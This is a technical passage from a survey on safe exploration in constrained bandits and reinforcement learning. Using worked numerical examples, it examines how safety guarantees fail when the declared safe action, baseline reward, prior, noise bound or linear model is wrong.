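This is a third of the published figure. The original proof uses rewards of up to 4, although the theorem limits them to 1, and underestimates how much the learner finds out from each play. Correcting both errors changes the constant but not the dependence on 1/Γ².

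The theorem shows that hard problems exist for every margin, but it doesn't show that every problem with a small margin is hard. In the construction, all the costs lie within 2Γ of the limit, whereas an arm with a cost near 0 or 1 would take only a few plays to classify. Even so, with Γ = 0.01 and C = 0.5, the learner could initially play an untested arm in only about 2% of rounds.

The 2024 paper adds the reward of the safe action, r₀, to the bound. With rewards of at most 1, the margin term becomes

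(1 − r₀)/(21Γ²),

so a safe action that is already close to the best possible reward adds little unavoidable regret. For r₀ = 0.5 and Γ = 0.1, the term is only 2.4. In the earlier two-dimensional example with the same margin and a reward gap of 0.5, S-COLTS lost over 100,000 in reward by replaying its safe action. A better algorithm might therefore save most of that loss.

It is also unclear whether the margin Γ has to affect the long-run rate. In the upper bounds for S-COLTS and LC-LUCB, the √T term has a factor that grows like 1/Γ, but in the lower bound the margin appears only in a separate term that doesn't grow with T. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether that term's 1/Γ² dependence is the best possible.

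### When the declared action is unsafe

All the hard guarantees assume the declared action really is safe. Suppose an engineer gives S-COLTS an action whose expected cost is 0.1 above the limit. The learner starts by playing it to measure its margin, and the estimate settles near −0.1. The learner stops this phase only when the margin is clearly positive, which can't happen unless the confidence interval is wrong, an event with probability at most δ. Otherwise it keeps playing the unsafe action, and after 10,000 rounds the total violation is 1,000.

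The measurements would reveal the mistake much earlier. With δ = 0.1 and a noise scale of 1, the whole confidence interval lies below zero after about 1,800 plays. A practical version could then stop and alert someone, but Gangrade and Saligrama's published algorithm has no such rule. An action exactly on the limit would also keep the learner in the measuring phase forever, which would be safe but would prevent it from ever trying anything better.

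Other algorithms don't test the declared action at all. LC-LUCB uses the cost it was given for the safe action instead of estimating it. If the engineer enters 0.3 when the true cost is 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the action passes the safety test in every round, regardless of the measurements. The mistake can also distort the estimated costs of other actions, because the learner subtracts part of the declared cost from each measurement.

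Safe-LTS has a similar weakness. Its test for action 0 reduces to 0 ≤ C, which is always true. If doing nothing is harmful, the learner can't discover this by doing nothing, because the ridge formula multiplies each cost measurement by the action, which is 0.

### When the baseline's reward is wrong

A conservative bandit can't start from an unsafe baseline in this sense, because the constraint is defined relative to the baseline. The danger is a wrong figure for its reward. Suppose the baseline earns b per round but the company enters b′. After t rounds, n of them baseline plays, the CLUCB test requires the learner's own choices to have earned at least

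b′((1 − α)t − n).

If b′ is 20% too low, this requirement is also 20% too low. With b = 0.5, b′ = 0.4, α = 0.1 and 1,000 baseline plays in the first 10,000 rounds, the learner's own choices need to earn only 3,200 instead of 4,000. The baseline plays actually earned 500, so the total could be 3,700. That is 74% of what the baseline alone would have earned, but the company would believe it had at least 90%.

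The error matters less in the early rounds. While the test assigns zero reward to the learner's own choices, it allows one trial for every nine baseline plays, whatever the value of b′. The error has more effect once the learner relies on the estimated rewards of its own choices.

CLUCB cannot correct an error in the baseline reward it is given. It updates its confidence set only after the learner's own choices, because Kazerouni and colleagues assume that baseline plays provide no new information. Their version for unknown baseline rewards avoids this problem by using all the data.

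CLUCB sets its floor on reward as a share of the baseline's reward. If rewards are never negative, overstating the baseline's reward is safe in CLUCB and only makes the learner explore less. In Khezeli and Bitar's model, the floor is a fixed number, so overstating the baseline's reward also overstates the room above the floor, and the learner's random changes can be too large. A cautious estimate of the baseline's reward is therefore a low one when the floor is fixed and a high one when the floor is a share of the baseline.

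### Safety that depends on the patient

A blood thinner that is safe for most patients can be dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer. In a linear model, the learner can account for this by using vectors that describe both the patient and the treatment, so each new patient brings a new set of actions.

Pacchiano and colleagues allow the action set to change in every round but require every set to contain the same safe vector x₀. Since expected cost depends only on the vector, x₀ must have the same expected cost for every patient. Giving no treatment may meet this condition if the cost measures only the harm that treatment adds. A blood thinner would not meet it, because its risk varies with the patient.

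LC-LUCB splits the cost of each action into a part along x₀, which it can calculate from the known cost c₀, and a remainder, which it estimates. It otherwise chooses actions like the inflated UCB method that Moradipari and colleagues tested against Safe-LTS, but its inflation factor also takes account of the safe action's reward:

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(C − c₀).

The proof takes the best safe action for the current patient, moves it towards x₀ until it passes the test, and compares each choice with the result. The proof therefore still holds when the next patient has different options. The regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/Γ)d√T.

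As with S-COLTS, the options can be a few drugs, each available at any dose. The learner then needs to compare the safe action only with each drug's highest dose that passes the test.

In simulations, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS. However, the set of actions was the same in every round and the safe action was 0, so the simulations did not test action sets that change from patient to patient or a safe action with nonzero cost.

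Hospitals are more likely to have a safe policy, which chooses a suitable treatment for each patient, than one treatment that is safe for everyone. But a policy is harder for the learner to use because the safe treatment's vector and margin vary by patient, so LC-LUCB can't subtract a single known cost from its measurements.

Measuring a safe treatment repeatedly isn't enough, because it gives only the average margin below the cost limit. If half the patients have a margin of 0.19 and the other half 0.01, the average is 0.1. A change in treatment that raises each patient's expected cost by 0.1 is safe for the first half but puts the second half 0.09 over the limit. The learner needs a lower bound on the margin for each kind of patient, which a list of safe treatments doesn't provide.

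Baseline methods avoid part of the difficulty by assuming that the learner knows the baseline policy's reward in every round. A varied policy also has the advantage of providing data in more directions than a single safe action.

The mix of patients can also change during a trial. If later patients are older, a margin measured on the early ones may be too large. Sarkar and Sinha make no assumption about the order in which patients arrive, but they bound only the signed sum of violations.

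### Where the knowledge comes from

Doing nothing is the simplest candidate for a known safe action. Gangrade and Saligrama give the example of a zero dose of a drug. If the constraint limits the drug's side effects, a zero dose causes none, so its safety margin is the whole limit, the largest possible. But doing nothing is unsafe when the constraint concerns the illness itself, such as a minimum survival rate. It may also have a large reward gap, which raises the regret.

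Historical data can support a different choice of safe action, but ruling out rare harms requires many observations. To show with 95% confidence that a side effect occurs in fewer than 1% of patients, a hospital needs about 300 treated patients without a case. The remaining 5% chance of error adds to the algorithm's own failure probability. If that is also 5%, the combined guarantee is only 90%.

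Past patients may also differ from future ones. If doctors gave a drug mainly to healthier people, its record will look better than it should. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that data from a baseline policy may cover only a limited part of the parameter space. Doctors can learn from years of experience that a treatment is safe without learning how far the learner can safely depart from it.

The current policy is often the most practical source of a known safe action, because a company usually has plenty of data on its cost and reward. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest thinking of the safe action as the current policy. But long use doesn't prove that a policy meets a cost limit, especially if the limit is new or the company is introducing it because the current policy causes too much harm. Written rules can also leave out part of what makes a policy safe in practice, such as a doctor's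 decision to make an exception for a frail patient. An algorithm that follows only the written rule may give that patient the standard treatment.

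## What the guarantees assume about the prior and the model

Safe-LTS, SCLTS, S-COLTS and LinCCB-TS all draw reward vectors from a posterior-like distribution, but they are not meant to depend on a correct prior. Their theorems hold for any fixed θ* and μ* if expected rewards and costs are linear and the bounds on the unknown vectors (S) and the noise (R) are correct.

CMDP-PSRL, PSConRL and Safe PSRL depend much more on the prior, because their bounds hold on average over true models drawn from it. They don't need linearity, but they need a list of states that captures everything relevant to what happens next. If hidden wear makes a machine more likely to fail and the states leave it out, the learner's posterior covers only models without the wear, and none of them describes the real machine correctly.

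### A credible set can certify an unsafe action

Suppose that an action is a number x between −1 and 1, its expected cost is μ*x with μ* = 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. Actions up to 0.5 are therefore safe, and action 1 has an expected cost of twice the limit. The noise scale is 0.1, and the learner estimates μ* by ridge regression with λ = 1. In Bayesian terms, this is a Gaussian prior on μ* with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1/√λ = 0.1. The true slope is ten standard deviations from the prior mean, even though λ = 1 looks like a harmless default.

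Before any data, the one-sided 95% credible bound on the slope is 1.645 × 0.1 = 0.16, so the learner considers every action safe. A stricter bound would hardly help. Under the prior, the probability of a slope above 0.5 is about three in ten million, so even a 99.9999% bound would admit action 1.

Now let the learner play 0.3 ten times and let the noise happen to be zero. V_t rises to 1.9, the estimated slope is 0.9/1.9 = 0.474, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.0725. The credible bound is then

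0.474 + 1.645 × 0.0725 = 0.593,

which permits actions up to 0.5/0.593 = 0.84. The confidence set of Moradipari and colleagues, with S = 1 and δ = 0.05, has a radius of 1.232 at this point. Its upper bound is

0.474 + 1.232/√1.9 = 1.368,

which permits actions up to 0.37.

| Safety test | Largest action permitted before any data | After ten plays of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Credible bound, prior standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 |
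| Credible bound, prior standard deviation 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Confidence set, S = 1 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Confidence set, S = 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Data eventually correct the bad prior. If the noise were zero and the learner always played the largest action its credible bound allowed, it would exceed the limit for roughly the first 130 rounds and stay within it after that.

The second row of the table shows that credible sets can be safe. With λ = 0.01, the prior standard deviation is 1, and the true slope is unsurprising under that prior. The credible bound is safe in both columns, and after ten plays it permits more than the confidence set does. A reasonable prior can therefore make a learner safe and less cautious, but the learner can't tell from the prior alone whether that prior is reasonable.

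### Wrong values of S and R

The last row of the table shows that a confidence set also fails if S is too low. The ridge penalty pulls the estimated slope 0.53 below the true one. The term √λ S adds 0.73 to the upper bound when S = 1, which is enough to cover this error, but only 0.07 when S = 0.1.

A very large S is safe but slows learning. With S = 10, the learner can start with actions up to 0.049, and a hundred noise-free plays of that size raise the limit only to 0.053.

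Understating the noise is also dangerous. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but the learner assumes R = 0.1 and has the correct S. After the learner has played 0.3 a thousand times, there is an 11% chance that the upper bound lies below the true slope, although the confidence set is supposed to fail with probability at most 5% over all rounds.

The same problem arises in safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses Gaussian processes to model functions that need not be linear. The counterpart of S is a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which roughly measures how sharply the function can vary. If the bound is valid, the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the function, according to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016).

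Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently cannot derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine. In their simulations, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the full paper behind these results, adds that a very cautious bound can stop the algorithm from exploring at all.

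As far as they knew, every earlier implementation of the most popular family of algorithms had replaced the theoretical radius with a constant, usually 2. This makes the confidence interval roughly a 95% credible interval again, and it failed even on fairly easy problems.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the norm from data, with statistical guarantees. They tested their method on a real inverted pendulum. This removes the most arbitrary input, but some assumption about the function is still needed, because measurements in one region can't by themselves rule out a sharp rise in another.

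### When the cost is not linear

Suppose a drug dose x has expected harm x² and the limit on harm is 0.5, so doses up to 0.71 are safe. The learner has given a dose of 0.3 a thousand times, as S-COLTS might do to measure the margin of a known safe dose. The average harm is 0.09, which fits a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.3. With S = 1, R = 0.1 and no noise in the data, the upper bound on the slope is 0.43. The learner therefore classifies a dose of 1 as safe, although its expected harm is twice the limit.

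After only ten doses, the learner would have stopped at 0.48, which is safe. The extra data made the learner less safe because they narrowed its confidence set around the wrong line.

If the designer knows that the cost never differs from some linear function by more than ε, the learner can protect itself by adding

ε(1 + √n ‖x‖_{V⁻¹})

to the upper bound for action x after n plays. The width ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so this allowance never disappears. For the cost x², the smallest possible ε is 0.17, and after the thousand doses the learner could go no higher than 0.33.

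Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on limits on how steeply the function can change and how large the noise can be. If the cost of a dose rises by at most 2 per unit and the noise never exceeds 0.1, a measured cost of 0.09 at dose 0.3 proves that doses up to 0.455 are safe. By measuring each new dose in turn, the learner could get close to 0.63 if the noise stayed at zero. Engineers can sometimes obtain a limit on steepness from physics or a good simulator. For a drug's side effects, finding such a limit may be as hard as finding S.

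Non-linearity also affects reward. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm whose regret bound over T rounds is of order d√T + ε√d T when rewards differ from a linear function by up to ε. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about a third of the first after 10,000 rounds and about three times the first after a million.

Thompson sampling can also settle on the wrong action when no model in its prior is right. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour for two actions, including a self-confirming case. Suppose the true average rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, but the learner considers only two models, (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). Playing the first action produces data that favour the first model, under which the first action is better. The learner may therefore play it forever and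 lose an average reward of 0.1 per round.

The linear methods also need cost measurements that are right on average and a fixed cost vector. If a sensor reports only 80% of the true cost, a learner that uses its readings uncorrected will eventually accept actions that cost 25% more than the limit. If the slope in the one-dimensional example doubles from 0.5 to 1 halfway through 2,000 noise-free plays of 0.3, the learner's final estimate is about 0.75, and its confidence set permits actions up to 0.59.

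### What an average over the prior hides

Suppose a theorem limits the expected violation, averaged over the prior, to 10. If one model has a prior probability of 1% and the violation is zero in all the others, the violation in that model can be as high as 1,000. A hospital treats one patient population, and if the unlikely model is the one that describes it, the theorem gives the hospital very little protection.

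The signed sum in Safe PSRL's theorem allows an even larger violation. If the total cost in the other models is 50 below what the limit allows, the violation in the unlikely model can reach 5,950 without raising the average above 10.

These figures assume that the prior is right. If the unlikely model actually describes 20% of hospitals, the average violation is 200 even in the first example. Safe PSRL's theorem also gives no protection if the real model is outside the restricted set its prior allows.

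A high-probability guarantee such as that of Safe-LTS instead limits the chance of any violation to δ in every model within the assumed bounds, including unlikely ones. If a violation does occur, the theorem does not limit the total violation.

### How much reward a wrong prior costs

Most theory about wrong priors concerns reward. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied two actions and two possible models. If the true model has prior probability p, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small. With T = 10,000, √(T/p) is 1,000 for p = 0.01 and 141 for p = 0.5. Dividing an ordinary Bayesian bound of order √T by p would give 10,000 for p = 0.01, so the learner recovers from a bad prior faster than that simple argument suggests.

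The lower bound uses a problem with two models and two actions. One action has the same average reward in both models. Only the other action gives any information, and it is slightly better in the true model. A learner that assigns the true model a 1% probability tries the informative action in about one round in a hundred, so it takes a long time to correct its belief.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, cover much more general problems. Let H be the number of rounds, B the largest possible difference between two actions' average rewards, and TV the total variation distance between the correct prior and the one the learner uses. (This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.) The wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

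2H² · TV · B.

With H = 10, TV = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With H = 100, the bound is 200, which is more than the 100 the learner could lose. The bound grows with the square of H because a different choice in one round changes the data and so can change all later choices. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a constant in the worst case.

This result is about reward, but it should also apply to expected excess cost when the learner chooses actions from a single posterior draw. A posterior draw changes only slightly when the prior changes slightly. The argument doesn't apply to a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as a posterior quantile test, because a tiny change in the posterior can move an action from forbidden to allowed.

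They also propose learning the prior from earlier tasks, for example previous users of a news site. The learner explores in the first few tasks, estimates the prior from them and uses it in later tasks. This could help a safe learner too, but their exploration has no safety constraint, so the users or patients in the first tasks would bear the risk.

A learner can take a long time to correct a confidently wrong prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) gives an example with eight dose levels of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil. The prior puts 80% of its weight on a dose that is wrong for the patient, and the right dose keeps the drug in its target range 20 percentage points more often. Any learner that favours the doses it believes most likely to be best must incur a loss equivalent to about 30 wrong doses before it can identify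 the right one with 99% confidence. The example assumes only 12 treatment cycles, so treatment would end first.

In their simulations, however, a prior based on a simplified model of how the body processes the drug reduced regret by a factor of 1.79 compared with standard dosing. It remained better even when they deliberately biased the model. The reward penalizes overdoses and underdoses equally, so these results don't measure toxicity separately.

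Hamidi and Bayati's examples of failure without inflated noise also concern reward alone. In one, the learner tries each of two unknown quantities once and then measures the more promising one again. If the real noise is zero but the learner assumes a scale of 1, its estimates are biased by about 0.05 per pair. This does little harm with 100 independent pairs, but with 10,000 the biases add up, and in a typical bad case the learner picks the good action less than once in a million rounds. With a confidence set, by contrast, overstating the noise only makes the learner more cautious.

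*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested four families of priors in simulations, and regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds with all four. This is reassuring, but changing a prior's shape is a milder test than giving the truth almost no weight.

*Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) shows that a wide prior adds relatively little to the regret bound. For ten features, actions of length at most 1 and a noise scale of 1, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises a one-off term in the bound from about 32 to 316, ignoring logarithms. The main term is about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. The theorem assumes that the prior is correct, but it suggests that designers unsure of their prior should choose a wide one. Under a safety constraint, a wide prior would have a further disadvantage, because the first actions would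 have to be smaller.

### Bounding harm by the worst plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a posterior for safety without assuming that the true model is drawn from the prior. They assume that one of the theories under consideration is correct. The learner uses the highest prediction of harm from any theory that is still plausible, because averaging the predictions can give a low estimate even when the correct theory predicts harm.

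The main assumption is that the true hypothesis is on the learner's finite or countable list and has a prior probability P* above zero. The learner ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable under the posterior and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in this set forever. As long as it does, the true probability of harm in each round is at most the highest one predicted by any hypothesis in the set.

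Like Liu and Li's analysis, the proof uses the fact that when the learner updates by Bayes' rule, the expected value of 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior probability never rises. The chance that this probability ever falls below δP* is therefore at most δ. The argument holds even when the learner chooses its own data, as every bandit algorithm does. A simpler result for independent data from a fixed source is that, after enough observations, the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives a valid upper bound. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

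Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the probability that an action causes harm is 0.001, 0.05 and 0.9 under them, respectively. The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.023. With α = 0.05, the set contains the first two hypotheses and the bound is 0.05. With α = 0.01, it also contains the third and the bound rises to 0.9. But for δ = 0.05, the theorem applies at α = 0.01 only if the true hypothesis had a prior probability above 20%.

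Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit with ten arms that "explodes" and ends the episode if a reward is too high. The rewards depend on ten unknown yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at first. The learner usually picks actions with high expected rewards, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. They ran each setting for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 rounds.

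The guardrail rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average prediction. In this problem P* is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per round, because taking that risk in 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

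The theorem does not bound regret, and a hypothesis that predicts harm from harmless actions can stay plausible for a long time. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the posterior for realistic models. The safety bound can fail if the true hypothesis is not among those considered, because the posterior may concentrate on a hypothesis that fits the data best but underestimates harm.

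The learner can avoid having to choose α below δP*. The same proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior probability stays at least δ times its prior probability. The learner can therefore keep every hypothesis whose posterior is at least δ times its prior, without knowing P*. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* uses the same principle for continuous parameters.

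In the one-dimensional example with the badly wrong prior, this set runs from 0.23 to 1.77 after the ten plays. It contains the true slope of 1 and permits actions up to 0.28, whereas the credible bound from the same prior permits actions up to 0.84. A bad prior widens this kind of set but does not invalidate it. But before any data, the set contains every possible slope, so only the action 0 is certainly safe. The learner still needs a bound such as S to choose its first nonzero action safely.

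### Checking safety in many sampled models

Drawing enough models at random can also give a safety guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many models of how a system moves and requires each policy to meet a tightened cost limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to the real system, the policy is also safe there.

They model the system with a Gaussian process and assume a known bound B, in the RKHS norm, on the error of its prior mean. To make it likely, with probability 1 − δ, that at least one draw from the prior is close to the truth, the learner needs about

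log(1/δ) · exp(k(B²/2 + φ))

draws. Here k is the number of quantities that describe the system's state, and φ grows as the required accuracy increases. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 2, the exact formula gives 35 draws for one quantity and about 66,000 for four. With one quantity and B = 3, it gives about 2,000. If B is too small, the learner may draw too few models and miss the truth.

Vignola and colleagues also assume that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, in every model the initial bound allows. This is stricter than Safe PSRL's assumption and amounts to having a known safe policy. They found that far fewer draws than the formula requires were enough in simulations and on a real robot. For larger problems, they replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, which the safety theorem doesn't cover.
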